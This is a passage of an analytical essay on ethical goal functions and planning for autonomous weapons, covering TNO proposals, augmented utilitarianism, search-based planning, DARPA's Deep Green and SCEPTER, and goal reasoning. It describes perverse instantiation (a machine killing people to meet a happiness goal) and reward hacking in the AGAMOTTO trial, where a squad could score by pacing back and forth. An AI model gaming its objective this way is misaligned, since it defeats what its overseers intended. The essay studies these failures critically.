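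AI researchers call this problem "perverse instantiation", meaning that a machine meets its stated goal in a way that the people who set the goal never wanted. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) collects examples from other writers. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make everybody happy kills everybody, since nobody unhappy is then left. (Kester also co-wrote the TNO proposal.) *Moral programming* (Aliman and Kester, 2022) quotes a more ordinary example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 imagined an automatic bottle factory set to maximise output. The factory bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A military staff that scored its weapons by the number of bombs dropped would be making the same mistake.

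A formula can reward a machine for creating the problem it then solves. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (2022) gives the example of pushing a baby into a pond and then rescuing it. People do not do this for credit, because they know that others would blame them for the push. A robot that earned points for each rescue and lost none for the push would have no such reason to refrain.

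### Valuing the whole transition

Aliman and Kester trace part of the problem to formulas that depend only on the end state. They write such a formula as U(s′), where U is the value and s′ is the situation after the action. Suppose a machine has the goal of making all people flourish, and secretly kills people until the few who remain all flourish. U(s′) is high because the end state contains only flourishing people, even though the way the machine reached it was wrong.

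Their remedy, augmented utilitarianism, replaces U(s′) with Uₓ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation before the action, a is the action, s′ is the situation afterwards and x is the person judging. The function assigns a value to the whole transition as that person sees it. The theory describes how people judge, so that a society can put its own judgements into a machine. Despite its name, it doesn't share the utilitarian claim that people ought to maximise well-being.

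*Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) bases the change on psychology, mainly the theory of dyadic morality. According to this theory, people condemn an act more strongly the more clearly they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. A formula therefore needs information about the agent, the act and the victim. It also needs x because people with different bodily feelings, surroundings and past experience see the same event differently.

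Two attacks in the village could both end with "launcher destroyed, five dead". In one, the blast that destroys the launcher also kills five people in a nearby house. In the other, the drone first brings a house down on its five occupants to block the street, then hits the trapped launcher. A formula based only on the end state scores the attacks equally. A formula that assigns values to transitions can score the second far lower, because the drone deliberately attacked a home. The TNO proposal adopts this idea by assigning a value to every possible transition in its mission goal function.

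Nobody could ask every citizen about every transition, and Aliman and Kester accept that this would not scale. They suggest that a society agree on a list of measurable factors and then add up individual preferences:

U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ fₙᵢ(Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is a factor, or a cluster of related factors, such as the number of deaths. For each factor, person n chooses a curve fₙᵢ, which sets how value rises or falls with that factor, and a weight wₙᵢ. Each person's weights sum to one, so everyone has the same total influence. Legal rules can constrain the result. Experts, for example from the legislature, could stand in for the whole population, and society would revise the function at regular intervals, much as it holds elections.

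Adding people's functions together can lead to an action that none of them would have chosen. Suppose three legislators would set the village weight at 20, 30 and 1,000. By the averaging rule, the first two want an immediate strike and the third wants the drone to go home. If each has the same budget and counts every death equally, their combined function has a weight of about 77, and the drone follows the launcher. A majority vote would have produced a strike. How to combine the legislators' views is therefore another moral choice that the formula does not settle.

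Augmented utilitarianism can include morally important information that U(s′) leaves out, but people still have to supply it. The drone will avoid collapsing the house only if somebody thought to penalise deliberate attacks on homes, or chose factors that cover them. With 1,000 possible situations and ten actions, a formula for transitions needs up to ten million values, compared with 1,000 for a formula for end states. Aliman and Kester concede that only an approximation is feasible, and warn that an attacker could look for cases the function misjudges.

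There is independent evidence that richer formulas are not enough. *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* found that functions combining the value of several states still fail to meet some fairly simple requirements. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs a dilemma in which one option is clearly better but a computer cannot recognise which. That dilemma is contrived, and it matters less for a drone than the ordinary problem of factors left out of the formula.

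By 2022 Aliman and Kester were presenting their framework as a fallible scaffold that people must keep updating. They quote the physicist David Deutsch's objection that choosing among existing options by a fixed formula leaves out the creation of new ones. Today's language models can easily generate new options, which weakens the objection, but the formula would still have to assign values to consequences that nobody considered when writing it. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* describes a model with which a car could "calculate the morally just behaviour in every imaginable situation", which is a stronger claim than anything in this research supports.

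### What TNO has tested since

Elands and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the claimed benefits "remain to be validated" and announced experiments on how people choose between outcomes. TNO's later military papers are more cautious about goal functions.

Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, treat the formula as one part of a longer process. A team that includes lawyers, legislators, soldiers, engineers and campaigners lists the ways a system could cause unintended harm, then decides whether the system needs a mathematical "harm model". Elands and colleagues think simple rules may be enough for a predictable system in a limited setting, such as the Goalkeeper gun that defends Dutch warships.

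The paper illustrates the harder case with an imagined attack on a United Nations compound. Small drones carrying grenades approach while refugees walk towards the gate, and the commander loses the video that shows where the refugees are. She switches the defences to automatic because they are designed not to shoot at drones above people. Then refugees report rocket artillery gathering in the village, which raises the question of whether to send the commander's observation drone there. The paper concludes that the human operator must take over if the function does not cover a situation. The scenario illustrates the method but does not test it, and the paper describes the whole method as "still heavily under research".

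A year later, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024), in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, listed the ethical goal function as one of fifteen methods and functions, alongside training soldiers and putting a fence around the machine's workplace. They say no method guarantees ethical behaviour. They also warn that developers may settle a moral question while turning a design into code, and note that people find it hard to put their values into words.

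The fullest test of a goal function so far concerns cars. For the TNO-funded study *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students. Each saw 24 dilemmas and chose between two actions by an automated car, or no action. The outcomes differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action and environmental damage. The researchers inferred the weight of each factor from these choices instead of asking for it directly.

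The resulting model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. Gros and colleagues attribute the low figure to real moral disagreement rather than careless answers, which is plausible because the participants passed attention checks. But such disagreement means the function describes an average that many participants would reject in a given case. Only 19% of participants thought the six factors fully covered the car's decision.

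In life-threatening cases, the first version of the model gave a severe breach of the law a larger penalty than the extra penalty for a death rather than a serious injury. This is surprising because every participant said that physical harm should always count, and about a fifth said that legality never should. However, the individual weights are unreliable because many of the estimates were strongly correlated, which led the researchers to simplify the model later.

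The study also leaves out the trade-off a weapon would face. In a pilot, physical harm dominated everything else, so the researchers made avoiding serious harm a fixed rule and used the weights only to compare options in the same band of severity. Participants never weighed a death against a minor injury, and none of the six factors was a benefit such as completing a mission. The experiment shows that researchers can derive a rough function from people's choices, but it has no equivalent of *w*. Gros and colleagues plan to show people the model's decisions in simulations and ask whether those decisions are acceptable.

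Other experiments have examined human control over moral decisions in medicine. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) at TNO tested ways of measuring that control while a person and an AI system decided which patients to treat in a pandemic. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, health professionals tried a similar simulation and found it believable. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* mentions a prototype for delegating tasks to robots and a laboratory measure of human control. None of this work tests whether a goal function makes a weapon choose well, so the central military claim of 2019 still appears unvalidated.

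### Whether lives and launchers share a scale

Enemark's objection that no common scale exists for lives and military objectives applies to *w*. Defenders of the formula can answer that commanders already make such trade-offs. A commander who accepted the invented chances and chose to follow the launcher would be acting as if *w* lay between 33 and 600. Defenders can therefore argue that the formula only makes an existing judgement explicit, so others can check it.

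But the same commander might act as if *w* were 50 in one village and 500 in the next, for reasons that make sense to a court but nobody listed in advance. A formula can describe each decision afterwards, but this doesn't show that a number fixed beforehand could have replaced the commander's judgement. Elands and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty, since they cited research on "taboo trade-offs", exchanges that people are reluctant to make, for their planned experiments.

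Aliman and Kester would also allow a function that leaves some outcomes unranked and refers those cases to a person. This responds to the objection, but it requires a working radio link, as does the 2023 advice that an operator take over in situations the function doesn't cover, and supporters want weapons that can plan partly because radio links fail.

Even if people's preferences fit on one scale, they may be bad preferences. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that adding up preferences shows what people want but gives no reason to think it right. If a culture puts less value on the lives of a minority, an accurate survey will build that prejudice into the machine. In a milder example, participants in the Dutch experiment were uneasy about favouring younger victims, but their choices did so anyway. Aliman and Kester can reply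 that they only offer a tool for encoding whatever values a society selects. This defends the tool but does not justify the society's choice of values. The problem is worse in war, because the villagers under the drone do not elect the legislators who set *w*. Heijnen and colleagues hope to involve citizens from the mission area, but do not yet have an established way to do it.

### Secret weights

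Publication is one of the main attractions of the TNO scheme, but an enemy can read a published function too. Suppose *w* is 100 and the enemy knows the chances in the table. If a strike that goes wrong would kill everyone near the launcher, the enemy can make the drone return home by keeping more than thirty people there. An armed force therefore has a strong reason to keep the weights secret, but secrecy would remove the public scrutiny that is supposed to justify them.

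A compromise that published the legislators' ethical function but kept the commander's mission function secret would not show the public what a life was worth, because only the ratio between the weights matters. Suppose legislators set *w* at 700, which makes the drone return to base when the launcher is worth 100 points. A commander could make it strike immediately by raising the launcher's value to 2,500 points, without changing *w*. The 2019 proposal requires the mission function to comply with the ethical one, but gives no numerical test for compliance. Legislators could supply one by capping the points for each type of military aim, and a court or parliamentary committee could inspect the mission functions in private.

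### Disagreement between countries

TNO expects values to differ between countries and change over time, so each state would write and update its own function. Gros and colleagues also expect the weights for cars to vary by jurisdiction. This is manageable for cars, which can follow the rules of the country they are in, but harder for a military coalition. If one ally sets *w* at 700 and another at 50, the first ally's drone leaves the village and the second's follows the launcher. A coalition commander who wanted an attack could send the second drone. The laws of war bind all the allies but don't specify a weight, though the allies could agree on a minimum.

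The way researchers ask the question also affects the answer. In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, members of the public had a limited budget to spend on design features for such systems. About a third opposed these systems when asked directly, yet they chose different combinations of features, with varying degrees of human control. Participants also cared about other values, such as reliability. A legislature that relied on a single survey could misjudge what its citizens want.

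### Red lines around the formula

The hard-coded red lines that Elands and colleagues suggest can lower the drone's average score. In the village example, suppose *w* is 20 and a rule forbids any action with more than a 5% chance of killing civilians. Without the rule, the drone strikes now for an average of 70 points. With it, the drone follows the launcher for an average of 58, a loss of 12 points. But the rule guards against a badly chosen weight, since no value of *w* can now produce the immediate strike.

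*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a goal function can itself express rules, for example by giving a forbidden action an extremely low value. An unlimited penalty for civilian deaths would stop the drone from ever attacking, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a death would outweigh the value of destroying any launcher. A usable prohibition therefore needs a threshold, which someone has to choose. In the approach Kim and colleagues propose, ethical principles state the conditions an action must meet, and observation establishes whether it meets them.

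Thresholds also have loopholes. Ten strikes that each carry a 2% chance of killing civilians all pass a 5% rule, but together they carry about an 18% chance that at least one will kill civilians. A limit on the total risk of a mission would close this loophole. No threshold can correct a bad forecast. If the drone estimates the risk of following at 2% when it is really 20%, it will comply with the rule and still expose the villagers to the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

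## Predicting possible futures

The village example used made-up probabilities. A real drone would have to calculate the probabilities in flight, using camera images and whatever information its designers had built in about launchers, explosions and people.

### What the machine must hold

Cameras don't show everything, so the drone needs a probability for each situation it might already be in. It also needs a model of what each action changes, such as how far a blast reaches. The launcher's crew and the villagers will act too, so the drone needs a model of how they respond.

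An immediate strike had a 0.2 probability of killing five civilians. That figure could combine a 0.4 probability that a family of five is in the nearest house, a 0.5 probability that they stay inside when they hear the drone, and a probability of 1 that the blast kills them all if they stay. Multiplying the three gives 0.2, so underestimating any one of them by half would halve the forecast.

New readings change the probabilities. Suppose a heat camera detects people in an occupied house 90% of the time and gives a false alarm at an empty one 15% of the time. If it reports heat, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, raises the chance that the family is at home from 0.4 to 0.8:

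(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.8

The strike now kills two people on average instead of one. With a civilian weight *w* of 20, its score falls from 70 to 50. If the chances of each outcome of following the launcher have not changed, following still scores 58, so a single camera reading has switched the drone from striking to following.

In general, the expected value of an action *a* is

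EV(a) = Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) U(s, a, s′)

Here b(s) is the probability that the present situation is s, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action turns s into s′, and U is the goal function. The reactions of the crew and the villagers are part of P. To plan several steps ahead, the drone adds the value of what it could do next:

Q(b, a) = EV(a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) maxₐ′ Q(bₒ, a′)

The symbol o stands for a possible sensor report after the action, and bₒ for the probabilities updated by that report. The "max" means that the drone will take its best next action once it has the report. Gathering information therefore has value of its own, since following the launcher may reveal whether anyone is near it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. At 0.99, a result a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and one a thousand steps away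 for almost nothing, so γ acts as a gradual planning horizon.

### Searching by sampling

No computer could work through the second formula exactly for a battle, because it covers every possible report followed by every possible action. Planning programs therefore try out a sample of futures. A common method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree in which each node is a situation and each branch is an action. *PlanU* (2025), a paper on planning with language models, sets out four phases, which the program repeats many times:

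1. Selection. Starting from the present, the program follows promising branches until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds a new situation there, such as "the launcher has stopped under a roof".
3. Simulation. It plays on quickly from that point, up to a set limit, and scores the result.
4. Backpropagation. It carries the score back to the start and updates the average for every branch along the path.

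The program has to divide its effort between options that have done well and options it has barely tried. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives a popular rule, which is to pick the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q is the action's average score so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the action there. C is usually √2 when scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose that after 100 trials the program has tried striking 60 times with an average of 0.6, following 30 times with an average of 0.55, and returning to base 10 times with an average of 0.4. The rule gives 0.99, 1.10 and 1.36, so the program next tries returning to base, the option with the lowest average and the fewest trials.

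*PlanU* points out that the standard method assumes an action always has the same result. This is true of a move in chess but not of firing a missile, which may miss. A planner for the drone would have to draw both the result of each action and the starting situation at random, so that the family is at home in 40% of the trials. When there are very many possible actions, the program can start with a few and add more as it runs more trials, a technique called progressive widening. In one version, the program considers about ten actions after 100 visits to a situation and about a hundred after 10,000. With this technique, the program might never try the best action or the enemy's most dangerous reply.

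### The cost of looking ahead

If each side has ten options at every turn, one exchange of moves can go 100 ways and six exchanges can go 10¹² ways. A computer examining a million of these futures per second would need about eleven and a half days. Sampling some of them is faster but can miss rare disasters. If an outcome has a one-in-10,000 chance, there is about a 90% chance that a thousand sampled futures won't include it.

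Errors also accumulate. If the model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step forecast is entirely right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a twenty-step forecast about 36%. A ten-step forecast would need about 99.5% accuracy at each step to be entirely right 95% of the time.

This standard is stricter than the one the drone has to meet. Its predictions need only be accurate enough to rank its options, and it can observe again after each step. New observations help the drone while it is following a launcher, but they can't undo a strike it has already made.

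Errors in war are also rarely independent. If the launcher is a wooden decoy, every predicted step that depends on a real launcher is wrong. Because errors are shared in this way, long forecasts can be right more often than the 60% figure suggests. But running more trials won't expose a shared error, because every trial starts from the same mistake.

### Deep Green

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, tried to build a planner of this kind for army headquarters. It asked for proposals in 2007 and called the programme Deep Green, after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A commander would sketch options for both sides on a screen. A component called Blitzkrieg would generate the futures that might follow, and another called Crystal Ball would use reports from the battle to estimate which were becoming likely.

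Blitzkrieg was meant to differ from ordinary combat models, which run the same fight many times and report a spread of casualties. Colonel John Surdu, who managed the programme, explained in AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* that it would produce different kinds of futures. When two forces met, one might collapse, one might break off and leave the other to decide whether to pursue, or both might withdraw with heavy losses, and an average would hide those differences. The aim was to analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes in the first phase, and in three minutes by the third phase.

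Crystal Ball would rate each future for likelihood, value and flexibility. It would discard the improbable ones and ask the commander for new options when a bad future was becoming likely. People would write most of the options, because field leaders generally did not want machine-made plans, according to the DARPA solicitation quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*. Discarding improbable futures saves computing time, but an enemy who makes the real attack look unlikely might get the software to discard it.

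In USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess*, researcher Paul Cohen explains that chess pieces stand still and then jump, while military units move continuously and commanders see only part of the field. His team's program therefore considered new choices only at the moments when units would meet or reach their goals, which keeps the tree of possible futures much smaller. The team tested its part of the system in Arena War, a last-man-standing computer game in which the human player typed in what he expected his opponents to do. The program could therefore warn him about the consequences of his own assumptions, but its forecast would have missed anything else an opponent did until it showed up in the game.

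Deep Green ended without its most important test, a trial against a live opponent. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) reported that military operators had tried a prototype in simulations, and described plans for live field exercises in 2011 and trials against a "live, intelligent enemy" in 2012. A year later, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) listed the programme as complete, with spending of $5.6 million in 2011, down from a planned $13.7 million, and nothing afterwards. The only exercises it mentioned were "virtual field exercises". It also stated that the technology had passed to the Army and had "radically reduced" planning time.

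Neither document gives a figure for the time saved or for how often Crystal Ball was right. A useful calibration check would have been whether events the software rated 20% likely happened about 20% of the time. Without such a check, Deep Green shows that engineers could build software to generate and track futures, but not that those futures resembled what real enemies do.

### The consequence engine

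More exact measurements come from a laboratory in Bristol, where the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings in which it could try out actions before taking them. Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) describes the engine as a governor that runs alongside the robot's normal controller and blocks bad actions without choosing good ones. In that form, it resembles a weapon that is allowed to use predictions only to hold fire.

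The engine started afresh every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of the future in each half second. The engine used that time to test about 30 possible actions for ten simulated seconds each, long enough for the robot to travel at most a metre. The simulator ran on a laptop linked to the robot by Wi-Fi. A weapon whose communications were jammed would have to run the simulator on board, which is much easier with today's small computing modules than it was in 2014.

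#### The corridor

*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes an experiment in which one robot travelled down a corridor while trying to stay at least 22 centimetres from five others moving at random. The paper compares a robot that used the engine with one that only reacted to nearby obstacles. Each version ran 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation. The "danger ratio" is the share of the run in which another robot was too close.

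| | Danger ratio | Time taken | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots, reacting | 25.2% | 19.6 s | 1.93 m |
| Real robots, predicting | 2.0% | 31.6 s | 2.65 m |
| Simulation, reacting | 22.3% | 25.3 s | 1.93 m |
| Simulation, predicting | 0.35% | 35.8 s | 2.45 m |

The predicting robot was much safer than the reacting one, but its journeys were slower and longer. The comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction, because the two robots also had different information. The predicting robot received every robot's position from an overhead motion-capture system. The reacting robot used infrared sensors whose range was deliberately much shorter than 22 centimetres, so it could not detect most breaches of the rule, though it did avoid collisions. A fairer comparison would have given the reacting robot the same position data and a simple instruction to steer away from anything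 nearby.

The predicting robot's danger ratio was about six times higher in reality than in simulation, even though its sensing was nearly perfect and the simulated robots ran exactly the same control code as the real ones. A drone would have neither near-perfect sensing nor an exact model of how a frightened villager will behave. Blum and colleagues compare their five robots to pedestrians absorbed in their phones.

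The corridor trials also show why a longer horizon is not always better. Simulation errors grew with time, and a robot that looked far enough ahead would predict that every action eventually led to danger and stop moving. Blum and colleagues kept the horizon between 7.5 and 15 seconds and ignored robots and destinations outside a limited area, which reduced the computation to about nine simulations per update. They also avoided most of the branching by assuming the robot would keep to one action throughout each simulation. They call the growth of the full search tree an unsolved problem and expect their method to scale badly to robots with more complex behaviour.

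#### The hole

In an earlier experiment, the robot used prediction to protect a second robot, which stood in for a person. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, sent the second robot straight towards a virtual hole it could not detect, while the first headed for a destination of its own. The first robot's rule was to take the safest action for itself if the second robot would be equally safe whatever it did, and otherwise to take the action least dangerous for the second robot. The rule could therefore send the robot off its course to intervene, as well as block bad actions. When the engine predicted a fall, the first robot drove across the second's path and made it swerve, which prevented the fall in every run.

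The researchers then added a second "person", so that two robots headed for the hole at once. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs. The robot saved one of them in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It often had time to save one but turned towards the first, then towards the second, and reached neither. Winfield calls this "dithering". The engine recalculated every half second and gave no weight to its previous choice, so small changes in the forecast kept reversing the decision. The team could have programmed a rule for choosing, but thought that ethicists should write it.

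In these runs, the engine's predictions were good enough to show that both robots were in danger. The failures came from how the robot acted on those predictions, so better forecasting alone would not have fixed them. The experiment was also very different from war. The team had told the robot where the hole was, its model of the arena could not change, and the robots it rescued were not trying to mislead it.

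### Planning research since 2022

DARPA returned to the problem with SCEPTER, the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency. It called for proposals in January 2022, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA SCEPTER project seeks to develop battle planning for complex military engagements* (2022). SCEPTER is meant to discover options itself, whereas Deep Green relied mainly on people for them.

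The programme's manager, Aaron Kofford, told Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) that chess suits computers because it is "well-bounded", with few and clearly defined moves each turn. A force entering battle has no such list. Three contractors tried different ways of making one:

- Charles River Analytics combined machine learning with human rules of thumb, such as a driver's habit of considering only left, right and straight on.
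- Parallax Advanced Research had experts draw flowcharts of which events can lead to which others. A retired Air Force master sergeant drafted one with almost a thousand events.
- BAE Systems used data from detailed military simulators to build simplified copies that run much faster.

All three methods shrink the tree by leaving things out, and someone has to decide what to leave out. Marco Pravia of BAE accepts that experts must judge which details a simplified copy can lose. In the village, a copy built to predict who wins could omit the people in the houses, because they have little effect on the fight. The planner would then search very quickly, but none of the futures it examined would include those people.

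DARPA's *SCEPTER* page reports that the system explores scenarios with up to 10,000 simulated units at 10,000 to 100,000 times real speed. At the top speed, it simulates a day of fighting in less than a second, so an hour of computing covers about 4,000 days. That is far more than any staff could play through, but still a tiny fraction of 10¹².

A program that tries thousands of plans in a simplified model and keeps the best will tend to keep those that benefit from the model's mistakes. DARPA addresses this by rerunning a few of the best plans in trusted detailed simulators and having people review them. This should catch errors found only in the simplified model, but not those it shares with the detailed simulators. Kofford said in 2023 that planners would judge whether the results were useful, and that SCEPTER was "a tool for humans". Usefulness to planners is a reasonable test for software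 that offers ideas, but it is too weak for a weapon that would act on those ideas without a planner to reject them.

#### A squad that did not learn to win

A much smaller project has published fuller results. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype meant to give a small-unit leader a machine-made plan within six hours on an ordinary high-end PC. It copies positions from the Army's mapping software into a simulator, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. In the test, about ten soldiers had to destroy a similar enemy squad in a replica of a village at a California training centre.

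Corbett gave 5 points for destroying the enemy unit and 0.45 for each enemy killed, with similar penalties for losses. To guide the learning, Corbett also gave 0.002 points for each move towards the enemy and deducted 0.0008 for each move back. Five versions of the training took between 2.6 and 3.8 hours each, well within the limit, but none reached the ratio of kills to survivors required for success. In the three versions with the highest scores, the squad neither killed nor lost anyone.

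Corbett thinks the program settled too early on routes that were only locally good. Another reason may be that its formula rewarded a step forward more than a distant victory. One of the three versions had no separate bonus for exploring, so its average of 8.2 points must have come entirely from moving towards the enemy. A step forward and a step back together earn 0.0012 points, so a squad could raise its score by pacing back and forth. With Corbett's discount factor of 0.99, a 5-point victory a thousand decisions away is worth about 0.0002 points now, a tenth of the reward for one step forward.

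The simulator could replay a leader's own plan, which Corbett expects to help with estimating travel times and likely casualties. But the simulated soldiers could not enter buildings or take cover in them, send out scouts, or call in artillery, and civilians did not affect the score. The learning program was given the enemy's expected position, so it did not have to search for the enemy. Corbett proposes starting the learning from the leader's plan instead of from random movement, but nobody has tested this in the system yet. The experiment used one graphics card and a learning method from 2018, so it is weak evidence about what the strongest current AI could do and better evidence about what a small unit could run on its own in the field.

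#### Models that learn the world

Winfield's team wrote its simulator's model of the world by hand, and Blum and colleagues judged in 2018 that learned models could not yet match its detail. Robots can now use learned models to search through possible actions. *WorldPlanner* (2025) replaces the simulator in a tree search with a model that has learned to predict how a scene will look after an action. A second learned model generates short movements, so the search considers only a few plausible ones. Both models include some randomness, so repeated runs give a range of futures.

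This removes much of the work of describing the world by hand, which would help a drone that arrives in a village nobody has modelled. But a model that predicts images learns from what cameras record, so it might produce a convincing picture of the street after an explosion without representing the family behind a wall. It will also be least reliable for actions that are rare in its training data, which are likely to include strikes beside occupied houses.

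### Opponents who deceive

None of the tests with published results included an opponent trying to corrupt the forecast, as opponents normally do in war. The economist Avi Goldfarb, commenting on SCEPTER in Live Science's *DARPA is funding AI to help make battlefield decisions*, expects adversaries to make the information less accurate. The AI researcher Toby Walsh adds that "battles rarely repeat", because enemies learn from their mistakes. Records of past battles are therefore a poor guide to how an enemy who has also studied them will fight.

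Suppose the launcher's crew puts heaters in every empty house, so that an empty house sets off the heat camera as often as an occupied one. If the drone's model includes this trick, a heat reading leaves the probability that the family is at home at 0.4. If the model doesn't include it, the probability rises to 0.8 as before, and the drone holds off striking an empty house. A crew that wanted the drone to kill civilians, perhaps for propaganda, could hide the family's heat instead.

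An opponent who also predicts is even harder to predict. Blum and colleagues expected that two robots with consequence engines would sway from side to side in a corridor, as pedestrians sometimes do, because each would assume that the other would just keep moving. Winfield later took up this case in *The pedestrian experiment* (Robohub, 2018), noting that almost all the earlier experiments had only one predicting robot. Game theory offers a partial solution for such contests, choosing at random among several options so that the opponent cannot exploit a pattern. Random choice may be acceptable for a drone's route, but it would be very hard to defend as a way of deciding whether to fire near a house.

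### Effects beyond the horizon

Surdu used the example of blowing up a bridge to explain indirect effects. It is easy to predict that no one will be able to cross, but the attack may also cut off the attacker's own supplies and keep local people from getting to work. Surdu wanted Deep Green to show commanders these later effects. The consequence engine looked ten seconds ahead, whereas destroying a bridge or well can harm people for months.

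The military gain from a strike often comes at once, while much of the civilian harm comes later, through lost water, medicine or income. A forecast with a short horizon therefore includes most of the gain but only part of the harm, which makes attacks look better than they are. Extending the horizon includes more of the later harm, but errors build up over the additional steps.

Those errors matter less for some indirect effects than the 95% arithmetic suggests. A village that loses its only well will run short of water, and knowing this doesn't require predicting every event of the next month. Chess programs face a similar difficulty, so they estimate the value of the positions where their search stops. A weapon's designers could likewise attach a lasting penalty to destroying wells, bridges and clinics, without simulating what follows. The penalty would be least accurate where the consequences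 depend on how people react, for instance if a strike leads the victims' relatives to join the war.

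## Changing goals and plans during a mission

Some of a plan's assumptions about places and people will be false by the time a machine acts on them. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) gives ordinary examples from army missions, such as a satellite picture that no longer matches the ground, a fallen tree that blocks the route, or mortar fire that hits the squad on its way. A robot travelling with the squad may not register the mortar fire, because its sensors can miss the shells and soldiers under attack will not stop to type in an update.

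The right response depends on how much of the plan has failed. Suppose the drone is following the launcher and plans to strike it on the open road north of the village. If smoke hides the road, the drone can repair the plan by changing only its flight path. If the launcher turns south, the drone can replan, which means working out a new course of action for the same goal. If the "launcher" turns out to be a water tanker, no plan for destroying it makes sense, and the drone needs a different goal.

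Researchers call this last ability goal reasoning. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), a survey of work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes it as a function β(s, g) → g′, which takes the current situation s and goal g and returns a goal g′ that may be new. According to Aha, it is useful only under two conditions. First, the human operator must be out of reach at least some of the time, because an operator who could always respond could also choose the goals. The technique is therefore meant for the times when human supervision is weakest. Second, there must be no complete table that gives the right goal for every situation, because with one the machine could just look up the goal.

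Goal reasoning seems to conflict with the TNO proposal, under which the machine may never change its goal function. The two are compatible if the machine adopts new goals only to score better on a function that people have fixed, but not all goal-reasoning systems work that way.

### Four steps from surprise to new goal

The best-known method is goal-driven autonomy. Its planner produces a list of actions and a list of expectations, which describe what the world should look like after each action. The drone's list might predict that the launcher will pass the last house at 14:05 and reach open road at 14:08, but at 14:05 the launcher is standing in a farmyard.

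1. Detect the discrepancy. The system compares the observation with the expectation, allowing some tolerance so that small errors do not set off an alarm. A launcher that has stopped is well outside the tolerance.
2. Explain it. The system searches for a cause. The launcher may have broken down, its crew may be hiding from the drone, or they may be preparing to fire.
3. Form a goal. The explanation leads to a candidate goal. A breakdown suggests waiting, while preparations to fire suggest warning the town or attacking at once.
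4. Manage the goals. The system ranks the new goal against those it already has and passes the winner to the planner.

The second step has the most influence on the outcome, because the same observation can lead to opposite goals. Gillespie and colleagues use a program called DiscoverHistory, which keeps an account of past events and revises it whenever an observation contradicts it. The program can add an event nobody saw, remove one it had assumed, change the order of events, treat an unknown person and a known one as the same person, or change its assumptions about the starting conditions. It tries these revisions until it finds an account that fits the observations.

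Their robot also listens to its squad. If a soldier shouts "Enemy sniper", the software records that an enemy exists, holds a sniper rifle and does not belong to the team. It then infers what the soldiers are doing, matches their actions to a library of known plans and picks a goal that fits with theirs. It also uses the plan it has inferred to help interpret the soldiers' latest actions. This saves time when the inferred plan is right, but when it is wrong, the robot can interpret new actions in a way that confirms it. Similarly, a drone that had inferred that a launcher's crew was preparing to fire could mistake a mechanic climbing onto the launcher for part of those preparations.

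### ARTUE

The first full system of this kind was ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that, according to Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues (2009), in *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox*, the University of Southern California developed for training naval officers. ARTUE controlled a Navy ship in three scenarios:

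| Scenario | Goal at the start | Surprise | Goals after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Identify nearby ships | A hidden submarine attacks | Find and destroy the submarine |
| Iceberg | Carry cargo between two points | Lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm begins | Seek shelter, and rescue people from a sinking ship |
| SubHunt | Find and destroy a submarine | The submarine lays mines | Sweep the mines as well |

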